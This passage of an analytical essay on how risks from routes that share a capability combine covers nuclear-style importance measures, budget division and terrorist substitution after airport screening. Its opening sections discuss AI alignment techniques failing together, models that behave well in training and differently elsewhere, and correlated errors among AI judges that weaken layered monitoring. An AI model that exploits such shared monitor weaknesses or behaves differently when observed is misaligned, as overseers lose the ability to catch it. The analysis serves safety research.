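Three of the techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. A variant replaces the human raters with another AI that follows written rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three depend on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce, and all three come after a first stage of training in which a model may already have acquired bad tendencies. They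 are also the cheapest of the techniques to use with today's models, so developers have a financial reason to choose defences that are likely to fail together.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't rely on debaters, but a system that became deceptive early might trick it. Dung and Mai conclude that the combination covers almost every condition on their list. But they also find that both techniques can fail when a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere, a weakness shared by every technique they examine except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain the world without pursuing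 goals. They expect Scientist AI to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for some time, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

They call the analysis exploratory, and it should carry limited weight because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Two techniques can also share a weakness without often failing together, because the definition of a weakness includes any condition that brings a non-negligible chance of failure. The table can show where to look for a common cause, but it can't supply a beta factor.

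There are measurements for a narrower kind of safeguard. Developers often have one AI judge the answers of another, and they may use several judges in case one is wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten such judges, built from five openly downloadable models with two styles of prompt each. They gave the judges pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known and recorded who got which pairs wrong. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. To turn this into a number of independent judges, the paper uses the formula

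n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, so even a unanimous verdict is roughly as much evidence as three or four independent opinions.

More accurate judges had more errors in common. Three leading models from different companies each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from several companies made almost no difference, as the correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

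Earlier work agrees about ability but is less clear about companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors, but it finds that sharing a developer or a base architecture adds to the correlation. Differences in the models and tests used may explain the disagreement. Either way, knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to whether it will catch what another model misses.

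Hossain and colleagues got more independent judgments by mixing models of different ability. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, on one of the two tests, the majority verdicts of the three leading models from different companies were more accurate than the mixture's, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so greater independence doesn't always make up for weaker judges.

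They also found that a single number can be misleading. When mistakes were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable. The beta factor has a similar limitation because it leaves out causes that disable some items but not others.

These judges were comparing ordinary answers, and nobody was trying to fool them. Ordinary errors only occasionally hit a weakness that every layer shares, but an attacker who can test the defences will look for one. The correlation measured on everyday mistakes is therefore probably lower than the correlation when a model or a person is trying to get past the monitors.

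### Routes that exclude one another

When two routes can't both succeed, their probabilities add up, as in the 60% row of the first table. Closing one lowers the total risk by its full probability, as long as the other doesn't become more likely. Rausand notes that events which exclude each other can't be independent, because learning that one has happened reduces the chance of the other to zero. If routes exclude one another and their probabilities add up to more than 100%, at least one of those probabilities is too high.

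Negative correlation can also be weaker. In Rausand's example, two machines shake or heat each other, so when one stops for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. Restricting the strongest AI models involves a similar trade-off, because wide access helps terrorists and narrow access helps a small group that wants power. Both dangers are possible in the same decade, but because they are negatively correlated, the total risk is higher than the formula for independent risks gives.

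Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, considers the risk from an artificial general intelligence hostile to humanity alongside the risk from the Great Filter, a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter*, describes the paradox as the puzzle of why we have met no extraterrestrials if life elsewhere is probable. On the Great Filter hypothesis, some step on the way to a lasting, spacefaring civilisation is extremely hard, and if that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it. Miller treats the two dangers as anti-correlated and assumes that at most one of them threatens us. One reason to think so is that an AI that destroyed its makers could then spread through space, so it wouldn't explain why space looks empty.

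Miller concludes that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each danger has a 20% chance of being real and the two are never both real, so the risk before any evidence is 40%. Suppose also a 90% chance that our methods of spotting dangers are sound, in which case we find evidence for a danger exactly when it is real. Otherwise the methods are worthless, and we find evidence for each danger independently, with a 50% chance.

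If we find evidence for the filter alone, the methods are probably sound and the risk rises to about 93%. If we find evidence for both dangers, the methods can't be sound, because the two can't both be real. The evidence is then worthless, and the risk goes back to 40%.

The result depends heavily on how the evidence can go wrong. Suppose instead that the two pieces of evidence are separate, and that each is four times as likely to turn up if its danger is real as if it isn't. Evidence for the filter alone then raises the risk from 40% to about 63%, and evidence for the second danger as well raises it further, to about 73%. Miller's optimistic conclusion holds only if the contradiction between the warnings discredits the way we got them.

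The argument also assumes that the dangers exclude each other, which is open to doubt. An AI might destroy its makers and then stay on its home planet or stop working. AI could then be the Great Filter, the possibility that Bailey's title raises. In that case, evidence for a hostile AI and evidence for the filter would support each other, and finding both would no longer be a reason for optimism.

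## Working out what closing one route is worth

Closing route A prevents a catastrophe only in the decades when A would have succeeded and B and D would both have failed. Once the capability they share exists, the three routes succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the capability has a 20% chance of arising. So

gain from closing A = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042

Subtraction gives the same answer. B and D by themselves carry a risk of 0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.116, and 0.158 − 0.116 = 0.042. For any route j that shares a capability with the others,

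gain = (chance of the capability) × pj × (chance that every other route fails)

where pj and the other routes' chances all assume that the capability exists. An analyst who skips that assumption and puts the routes' overall probabilities of 10%, 8% and 6% into the formula for independent routes gets 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.086, about twice the true gain.

The formula also assumes that the attacker carries on as before, so any switching to other routes has to come off the answer afterwards.

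### Weak and strong attackers

The face value of closing A is the 10% risk that A carries when B and D are ignored. Closing A lowers total risk by only 4.2 points, or 42% of the face value, because there is a 42% chance that B and D both fail. That share depends entirely on how good the attacker is at the other routes. The table compares the running example with a weaker and a stronger attacker, keeping the capability at 20%.

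| Attacker | Chance of each route, given the capability | Total risk | Face value of closing the first route | Real gain | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 5%, 4%, 3% | 2.3% | 1 point | 0.93 points | 93% |
| Running example | 50%, 40%, 30% | 15.8% | 10 points | 4.2 points | 42% |
| Strong | 90%, 90%, 90% | 19.98% | 18 points | 0.18 points | 1% |

Against the weak attacker, it's safe to judge the routes one at a time, because two of them will hardly ever work in the same decade. Closing a route that works nine times in ten barely reduces the risk from the strong attacker, who would nearly always succeed some other way. The reduction is also small for the weak attacker, who poses little risk to begin with, so closing a route removes the most percentage points of risk when the attacker's strength is in between.

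Often nobody knows which kind of attacker to expect. The capability might be equally likely to arrive in the weak form described earlier, with chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, or in the strong form, with chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If so, closing A lowers total risk by 3.6 percentage points, a little less than the 4.2 points calculated from the average chances.

### Why the second closure can be worth more than the first

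If a government closes A, then B, then D, total risk falls by 0.042, then 0.056, then 0.060. The reductions grow even though each route is less dangerous than the one before.

Closing B first would have cut total risk by only 0.028. While A is open, closing B helps only if A fails, which happens half the time, so closing A doubles the value of closing B. Closing A also doubles the value of closing D, from 0.018 to 0.036, and closing B then raises it to 0.060. In general, closing a route with probability p multiplies the value of closing each of the others by 1 / (1 − p). For the strong attacker the multiplier is ten, and successive closures cut risk by 0.18, 1.8 and 18 points. For the weak attacker the multiplier is barely above one, and the gains shrink slightly with each closure because each route is less probable than the one before.

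Closing all three routes removes 15.8 points of risk in any order, but the order affects how much protection people have if the work stops halfway. Closing D, then B, then A removes 1.8, 4.0 and 10.0 points in turn, so most of the benefit comes last. If all the closures cost the same, it is best to start with the most likely route.

These increasing returns can mislead a funder who judges each project separately. Suppose the funder pays for a closure only if it lowers total risk by at least 5 points. Closing A alone lowers it by 4.2 points, B by 2.8 and D by 1.8, so the funder rejects all three. But closing all three together would lower total risk by 15.8 points, more than the 15 required for three projects.

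The separate gains add up to only 8.8 points because they include just the decades in which exactly one route would succeed. Out of 1,000 decades, there are 88 of those. In another 70, two or three routes would succeed, so closing one of them would not prevent a catastrophe.

A measure against the shared capability does affect them. Halving the chance of the capability, from 20% to 10%, halves the total risk, a reduction of 0.079. That is nearly twice the reduction from closing A, though less than the 0.098 from closing both A and B. The advantage depends on the attacker. Against the strong one, halving the chance of the capability cuts the risk by 10 points, while closing a route cuts it by 0.18 points. Against the weak one, the reductions are about 1.2 and 0.9 points, so an analyst might reasonably choose whichever measure was cheaper.

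Halving the capability also halves the value of closing A, from 4.2 points to 2.1. Measures against different routes make each other more valuable, but reducing the capability makes every such measure less valuable. A government that has nearly eliminated the capability therefore has much less reason to work on the routes.

### The importance measures that engineers use

Engineers have several standard measures of how much each part contributes to a system's failure. Rausand's *Component Importance* describes six and notes that the literature doesn't define them consistently. The table applies five of those six to the running example, along with a measure called fractional contribution.

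| Measure | Calculation | Route A | Shared capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birnbaum's measure | Risk if the item were certain, minus risk if it were impossible | 0.200 − 0.116 = 0.084 | 0.790 − 0 = 0.790 |
| Improvement potential | Risk now, minus risk if it were impossible | 0.042 | 0.158 |
| Risk reduction worth | Risk now, divided by risk if it were impossible | 1.36 | No finite value |
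| Risk achievement worth | Risk if it were certain, divided by risk now | 1.27 | 5 |
| Fussell-Vesely | Chance that a failure involving the item occurs, divided by total risk | 63% | 100% |
| Fractional contribution | Improvement potential, divided by total risk | 27% | 100% |

Here, a "certain" route is one that is certain to work once the capability exists. "Improvement potential" is another name for the marginal value of closing a route.

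Birnbaum's measure shows how fast total risk changes as one item's probability changes. It depends on everything except that item's own probability. Multiplying it by A's probability gives the amount by which closing A lowers total risk, 0.084 × 0.5 = 0.042. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating the measure, and then spending most of the time on better data for the items that score highest. In the running example, overestimating A's chance by ten points would raise the total by 0.84 points, while overestimating the capability's chance by ten points would raise it by 7.9, so someone with a month for research should spend most of it on estimating the capability's chance.

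As Rausand points out, Birnbaum's original definition requires independent components, and the three routes aren't independent overall. The calculation works here because the capability has its own row, and A, B and D are independent once the capability exists.

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguished between the two "worths". Risk reduction worth helps to choose improvements, and risk achievement worth identifies the features that most need maintenance. A defence that already works perfectly can't be improved, but losing it could raise risk a lot. If a government has closed A and then lets the defence lapse, total risk goes from 11.6% back up to 15.8%. A budget based only on possible improvements would include nothing for upkeep.

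The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth as the measures in common use, with Birnbaum's as an occasional alternative. The popularity of Fussell-Vesely is unfortunate for judging closures because it can overstate how much risk a closure removes. For A, it is the share of catastrophes in which A is among the successful routes, which is 0.10 / 0.158, or 63%. Closing A removes only 27% of the risk, because B or D would often have succeeded as well. For the strong attacker, each route has a Fussell-Vesely score of 90%, but closing any one of them would remove 0.9% of the risk. For the weak attacker, the two figures are 43% and 40%.

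Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, recommend fractional contribution for setting priorities. They work for a company whose software calculates it, but the arithmetic supports their recommendation. They also note that some authors call fractional contribution "Fussell-Vesely", so a reader who sees a "Fussell-Vesely importance of 60%" should check which calculation produced it.

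When a defence shares causes of failure with others, its risk achievement worth depends on why it failed. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to handle this. Take the two safeguards from the previous section, each with a 1% chance of failing and a tenth of its failures shared. If one fails for a reason that clearly affects it alone, the other still has a 1% chance of failing. If nobody knows the reason, that chance rises to about 11%. If the analyst assumes a shared cause, it is 100%. The group calls this last assumption conservative, and their software lets operators return to the 1% figure once they have tested the other safeguard and found that it works.

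Rausand also shows that routes and layers call for different priorities. Separate routes resemble what engineers call a series structure, where improving the weakest part reduces risk the most, while layers of defence on a single route resemble a parallel structure, where improving the strongest part does. Suppose one layer fails 1% of the time and another 10%, independently, so that both fail 0.1% of the time. Cutting the better layer's failure rate by half a percentage point halves the risk, while the same cut to the worse layer's rate lowers the risk by a twentieth. In practice, that cut is usually harder to achieve in the better layer.

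### Dividing a budget

Few defences close a route completely. More often, a defender has to divide money among defences that each make a route somewhat less likely to succeed.

Elga and colleagues worked out how best to divide a budget among independent risks. For each risk, s is the chance that humanity survives it, and a, its "addressability", is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. The next dollar spent on a risk raises the overall chance of survival in proportion to a / s, so it should go to the risk with the lowest s / a, a ratio they call complacency. Spending on that risk raises its complacency until it matches the next lowest, and from then on the two risks share the money. Any risk whose complacency the others never reach gets nothing.

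This is why, in their example of the 4% and 40% dangers, five points on the first were worth more than forty on the second. Each point on the first counts 40% of the time, while each point on the second counts only 4% of the time.

The rule assumes independent risks, but it still works for dividing money among A, B and D, because they are independent once the capability exists and the spending makes no difference without it. Suppose the whole budget could raise any one route's chance of failing by 20 points. The complacencies are then 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for A, 3 for B and 3.5 for D. The first half of the budget goes to A, which raises its complacency to 3, the same as B's. A and B then split the rest equally, so A gets 75% of the money, B gets 25% and D gets nothing. This lowers total risk by 1.7 points, compared with 1.6 for an even split among all three.

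That's a small gain from getting the division right. Cutting the chance of the capability from 20% to about 17.8% would do just as much, and the rule can't be used to compare that option with the others because a measure against the capability affects all three routes at once.

In *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simpler rule. If the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which are more tractable, each should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers for a criticism contest, objects that Ord gives no justification for the rule, that its apparent source offers it only as a conjecture, and that some risks plainly differ in tractability. The split also depends on how "contribution" is measured. In the running example, A would get 42% of the money under the Fussell-Vesely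 measure and 48% under fractional contribution. Both are well short of the 75% it would get under the rule from Elga's group, assuming constant returns.

### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues built 120 problems for the experiment in which people divided an imaginary budget among three disasters. They drew the survival chances and addressabilities at random and chose problems whose best answers ranged from spending everything on one disaster to splitting the money equally. After passing a comprehension check, each participant solved six problems and explained each choice in a text box.

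Participants split their answers too evenly. On a measure of spread where a perfectly even split scores about 1.10, their answers averaged 1.03 and the best answers averaged 0.83. The researchers also fitted a simple model, with separate weights for addressability and the chance of survival, to people's choices and to the best answers. People gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it had in the best answers, and the chance of survival only about a quarter.

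Changing the wording of the problems didn't improve people's choices. The first experiment described how far money would lower the chance of disaster. In a second, Elga and colleagues described how far it would raise the chance of avoiding disaster. They analysed the answers of 797 people who saw that version and 492 who also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply each of those chances. That factor contains all the information needed to rank the risks. About 59% of the people who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Among those who passed, the correlation between average choices and the best answers was 0.52 with either new wording, down from 0.74 in the first experiment.

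The paper's claim that wording made no difference rests on mixed evidence. Its t-tests compare average allocations under the different wordings, and the difference is always exactly zero because each person's three shares add up to 100%, which makes the average share a third whatever people choose. A regression designed for shares also found no significant effect, and choices under the different wordings were strongly correlated. The safer conclusion is that none of the three wordings brought people close to the best answer.

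Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. That would also help the funder who turned down A, B and D separately. The experiments didn't test this advice, though it fits the arithmetic. Elga and colleagues also acknowledge that real spending usually has diminishing returns, which the experiments left out.

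### When the risks are small

After Elga described the study on the EA Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that its example problem is very unlike the real world. The three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving them all. Grilo thought near-term extinction very unlikely. If each risk is at most 10%, he argued, an analyst can add up the reductions and spend money wherever it removes the most risk per dollar.

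Elga mostly agreed, and noted that Ord had made the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero. Elga then calculated the effect for larger risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance raises the overall chance of survival 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%.

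This is reassuring for risks with little in common, such as an asteroid and a pandemic, but less so for routes that share a capability. A, B and D have overall probabilities of 10%, 8% and 6%, which look small enough to satisfy Grilo, but adding them up would imply that closing A cuts total risk by 10 percentage points, when the true figure is 4.2. For adding to work, each route's chance of success once the capability exists has to be small, and here those chances are 50%, 40% and 30%. Someone who thinks a hostile superintelligence is very unlikely, but would almost certainly succeed if it existed, should estimate a low total risk and still expect closing one of its routes to reduce that risk very little.

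### What curing cancer would do

Demographers have studied a much older version of the problem using real data. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, noted that cancer caused about 18% of deaths in the United States. One might expect a cure to lower deaths by 18%, or to change nothing, because everyone dies of something. Keyfitz named this the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

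The value of eliminating one cause of death depends on how long the people saved would live before something else killed them. Using 1964 death rates for American men, Keyfitz calculated that eliminating cancer would add 2.265 years to life expectancy, or about 3%. Cancer killed people only about ten years younger, on average, than heart disease did, so many of those saved would soon have reached the ages at which heart disease is common. Preventing deaths in childbirth or from tuberculosis had gained more, because the people saved were younger.

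As with routes, the gains from eliminating causes of death separately don't add up to the gain from eliminating them together. Suppose there are three equally deadly causes, the risk of dying is the same at every age, and life expectancy is 30 years. Eliminating one cause raises life expectancy to 45, and eliminating a second raises it to 90. The second gain is larger than the first, but Keyfitz described diminishing returns from successive medical discoveries. Medicine had already removed many of the causes that killed people long before another cause would have, and those that remained were "clustered together" in old age. Ending cancer but not heart disease is like closing one route against a strong attacker, who can take another.

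The time horizon matters for the same reason. Keyfitz calculated that in the first month after a cure, fewer than one in a thousand of the people saved would die of something else, so the immediate fall in deaths would be almost the full 18%. Deaths from other causes would offset more of that fall over the following years.

A longer period also reduces the value of closing A. Suppose the capability, if it arises at all, exists from the start, and each route has the same chance of success in a second decade as in the first. B now fails throughout with probability 0.36 and D with probability 0.49, so closing A keeps only 18% of its face value instead of 42%. The gain falls from 4.2 points to 2.6, because some of the catastrophes prevented in the first decade are only postponed to the second. Postponement can still be valuable, especially if people use the time to build other defences.

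Keyfitz's calculation assumes that the causes of death are independent. He thought the real gain was probably smaller, because people saved from cancer may be frailer than others of their age and so more likely to die of heart disease, and he treated his figure as an upper limit. He also suggested that cancer and heart disease might be alternative results of cell ageing, in which case eradicating either might make little difference and the right target would be ageing itself. Ageing would then have the same role as the shared capability in the running example. The categories on death certificates might also be mixtures of deeper causes, so that a campaign against one category would reach those causes only indirectly.

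## Attackers who switch methods and the record of terrorism

Closing route A in the running example lowers total risk by 4.2 points, but only if the attacker tries all three routes whatever the defender does. Few attackers have the money, people or time to do that. An attacker who can make only one attempt will choose the route that looks best. If a defender closes that route, the attacker will either take another or give up.

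Economists treat this as an ordinary choice on a limited budget. In Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders says that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do. When one kind of attack takes more resources, he expects them to switch to similar kinds.

Suppose a group has 120 units of money, people and planning time, and uses them to carry out six hijackings and six kidnappings, each of which takes 10 units. Airport screening then doubles the resources needed for a hijacking. The group could switch entirely to kidnappings and carry out 12, so screening would change the kind of attack but not the number. If it needs both kinds in equal numbers, it can carry out only four of each. If the police seize half its resources instead of introducing screening, it can carry out three of each.

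Economists call hijackings and kidnappings substitutes if making hijackings harder leads to more kidnappings, and complements if it leads to fewer. Enders makes a related distinction in the University of Alabama's *Look for Reduction in Terrorist Attacks, but Expect More Deadly Incidents*. Freezing a group's assets has an "income effect", which reduces its ability to attack by any method, while screening at airports has a "substitution effect", which encourages other kinds of hostage-taking or hijackings from foreign airports. Screening also has an income effect, because the group's 120 units buy less.

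### One attempt in the running example

Suppose the attacker in the running example can make only one attempt. The capability still has a 20% chance of arising, and routes A, B and D would then succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The attacker picks A, so

risk before closing A = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

This is lower than the 0.158 calculated earlier because the attacker gets no further tries. If a defender closes A, some attackers give up and the rest turn to B, the next best route. The share of blocked attempts that reappear on B is the substitution rate, s, so

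risk after closing A = 0.2 × 0.4 × s = 0.08 × s

| Substitution rate | Risk after closing A | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 10 points |
| 25% | 2% | 8 points |
| 50% | 4% | 6 points |
| 75% | 6% | 4 points |
| 100% | 8% | 2 points |

Even if every attacker switches, closing A removes 2 points of risk when each makes a single attempt, because B fails slightly more often than A. This is less than half of the 4.2 points removed when the attacker tries all three routes. Closing A would not reduce the risk from a single attempt by the strong attacker, whose routes all work nine times in ten.

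Closing routes one after another still brings increasing returns. With full substitution, closing A, then B, then D removes 2, 2 and 6 points. The last closure removes the most risk because the attacker has no other route left.

### Why fixed attack probabilities mislead

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that analysts cannot treat the chance of a terrorist attack as a fixed quantity, the way an engineer can treat the chance that a pump fails, because terrorists study the defences before they choose an attack. They were criticising a method the US Department of Homeland Security used, which multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage it would do.

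Attackers might even use the risk assessment to choose their method. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure, and so choose the third. Another attacker might attempt whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

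Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can strike one of two places, such as a north port, where an attack has a 60% chance of success, and a south port, where it has a 30% chance. A successful attack on an unprotected port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either.

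A conventional analysis predicts an attack on the north port and recommends protecting it heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack there would work. Six times in ten it would, and the attacker goes ahead. The other four times, the attacker turns to the unprotected south port. Expected deaths are then

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

if the defender protects only the north port, and 144,000 if the defender protects both lightly. If the attacker can learn very little in advance, the conventional advice is right after all. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker will know, which the defender may have no way of finding out. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad across the possibilities.

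They also suggest that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both ports thoroughly, but such research reduces the number of attacks while increasing the expected damage. An attacker who has researched both ports stays at home 28% of the time, because neither attack would work, and succeeds the other 72% of the time. An attacker who knows no more than the defender succeeds 60% of the time.

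Another of their examples matters more for estimating substitution. It uses invented figures to compare two types of attack, X and Y, by two kinds of attacker.

| Attackers | Attack X succeeded | Attack Y succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker do about twice as well with Y as with X. The overall figure for Y is low because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts. A defender who has only the bottom row would protect against X and expect attackers who switched to Y to fail nine times in ten. In the running example, B's 40% has to be the chance of success for the people who would otherwise have used A, because the past record of people who chose B could be badly misleading.

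### Defending against someone who is watching

Game theorists include the attacker's reaction in their calculations. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides resources between targets without knowing how the attacker values them. The attacker sees the allocation and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff, which is the target's value to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success. Bier notes that the "targets" can equally be different kinds of attack on one place, so the model applies to routes too.

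Protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely, and Bier concludes that a target can be "too secure". Suppose an attacker cares only about the chance of success. An attack on a museum would succeed 50% of the time and kill 10 people, while an attack on a railway station would succeed 40% of the time and kill 100. The attacker chooses the museum, so expected deaths are 5. If guards cut the chance of success at the museum to 30%, the attacker chooses the station and expected deaths rise to 40, so the guards do more harm than good even if they cost nothing. Bier adds that occasional small attacks may therefore be a sign of a successful defence.

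The extra security can still look worthwhile to whoever pays for it. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 storeys get it. If attackers move to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest towers are safer, but the public is barely safer overall. Owners who decide separately can end up in a security race and spend more in total than a single defender would. Governments have a similar incentive. *Counterterrorism*, a game-theoretic article, concludes that they tend to take too many defensive measures, which mostly protect whoever pays, and too little action against terrorists, which protects every potential target.

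Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, finds that a defender who moves first does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible. In the budget problem from the previous section, the whole budget could lower any one route's chance of success by 20 points. If the attacker makes a single attempt, spending the whole budget on A lowers A's chance to 30%, so the attacker uses B and the risk is 8%. Spending three quarters on A and a quarter on B lowers both to 35%, and the risk is 7%. An even split among the three routes leaves A at about 43% and the risk at 8.7%. The best division is the one that the rule from Elga's group gave, but here it removes more than twice as much risk as the even split. When the attacker was going to try every route, the two divisions removed almost the same amount.

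Bier also gives the attacker an opportunity cost, which is whatever the attacker would give up by attacking, such as money, goodwill or safety from retaliation. An attacker whose best remaining option isn't worth that loss doesn't attack. This is one way to explain a substitution rate. Suppose attackers' minimum acceptable chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 50%. All of them would use A. After A closes, the 80% who would accept a 40% chance move to B and the others give up. The substitution rate is 80%, and closing A removes 3.6 points of risk.

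When an attacker has very many equally attractive targets, the chance of an attack on any one of them approaches zero, but the cost of protecting it stays the same. Bier's centralised defender should then protect none of them and instead spend on intelligence or on raising the attacker's opportunity cost. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) likewise distinguishes protecting a single site from border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed because they act on a precondition that all the attacks share.

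These models make strong assumptions about the attacker. Bier assumes that the attacker sees every defence perfectly and, unlike some computer hackers, doesn't enjoy a challenge. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, describe earlier work as limited by its assumption that terrorists are fully strategic. If some attackers never look at the defences, closing their preferred route stops them without sending them elsewhere.

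In Bier's model, the defender generally gains by announcing well-chosen defences, because they steer the attacker towards less damaging targets. But guarding a site may reveal to the attacker that it is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines this dilemma.

### Hijackings after 1973

The best-known evidence on switching comes from airports. Between 1968 and 1972, there were 124 hijackings or attempted hijackings of US airliners. From 5 January 1973, a government order required airlines to search all passengers and hand luggage electronically for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten over the next three years.

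Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, estimated how many hijackings the new measures had prevented. He related the number of hijackings up to the end of 1972 to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings than the 11 that took place if screening had not been compulsory and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level.

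Landes found that the effects of capture rates and sentences on US hijackings stayed about as strong when he allowed for the possibility that hijacking had simply been a fad, as some people thought. He measured the fad by hijackings outside the United States, which also fell, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 afterwards. US capture rates and sentences had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, as one would expect if they had worked by deterring people in the United States.

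Screening was expensive, at $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred, not counting passengers' time. Cuba, for years the main destination of US hijackers, also agreed in February 1973 to extradite or punish them. The range of costs is wide partly because it depends on how much of the fall in hijackings Landes credited to that treaty.

His study is good evidence that closing a route can sharply reduce its use. But because he counted only hijackings, it can't show whether the people he thought were deterred did something else instead.

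### What rose when hijackings fell

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind, such as kidnappings, from the recent numbers of all kinds. They combined this with intervention analysis, which estimates how a series changes after a policy begins. Together, the two methods can show whether a measure against one kind of attack was followed by changes in the others.

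They found strong evidence of both substitutes and complements among the methods.

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal detectors in airports | Skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages in a building |
| Stronger embassies, in the long run | Barricade missions | Assassinations |

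Diplomatic incidents fell after metal detectors were introduced, so making one route harder seems to have reduced the use of another, as happens when methods of attack are complements. But Enders told Bocchino that once embassy buildings became difficult to attack, terrorists attacked embassy staff outside the grounds.

Enders went further, telling Bocchino that metal detectors led attackers to switch to other complex operations, such as kidnappings and hostage-taking, without changing the total number of incidents. This corresponds to a substitution rate of 100% in the running example, where closing A removes 2 points of risk instead of 10.

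A 2006 systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley for the Campbell Collaboration gives this some support. It combined five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6.25 per unit of time and other terrorist events rose by about 6.8. The combined effect on hijackings and other events was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises the review.

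Taken literally, those averages imply a substitution rate of 109%, but they aren't precise enough to establish that figure. The category of other events included deaths as well as bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking, so it didn't count only replacement attacks. The combined effect wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero, because substitution of 60% or 70% might look much the same in data this noisy.

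The five studies are also far from independent. Four used data from 1968 to 1988, and all of them looked at security measures from the early 1970s, so they mostly re-examined the same episode with overlapping figures. CrimeSolutions fairly rates the measures as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but total risk could have stayed the same even if hijackings fell.

Groups also change methods for reasons unrelated to defences. *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010), a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, argues that competition between groups, public opinion and political events also influence whether a group resorts to terrorism. If reasons like these made kidnapping more attractive in the 1970s, some of the rise in kidnappings would have happened without metal detectors.

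The figures could also miss other switches. A group might give up terrorism for open warfare, and a database of terrorist attacks wouldn't record the warfare as a replacement. *A transformation of political violence* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) discusses substitution and complementarity between terrorism and civil war.

### Terrorists and other hijackers

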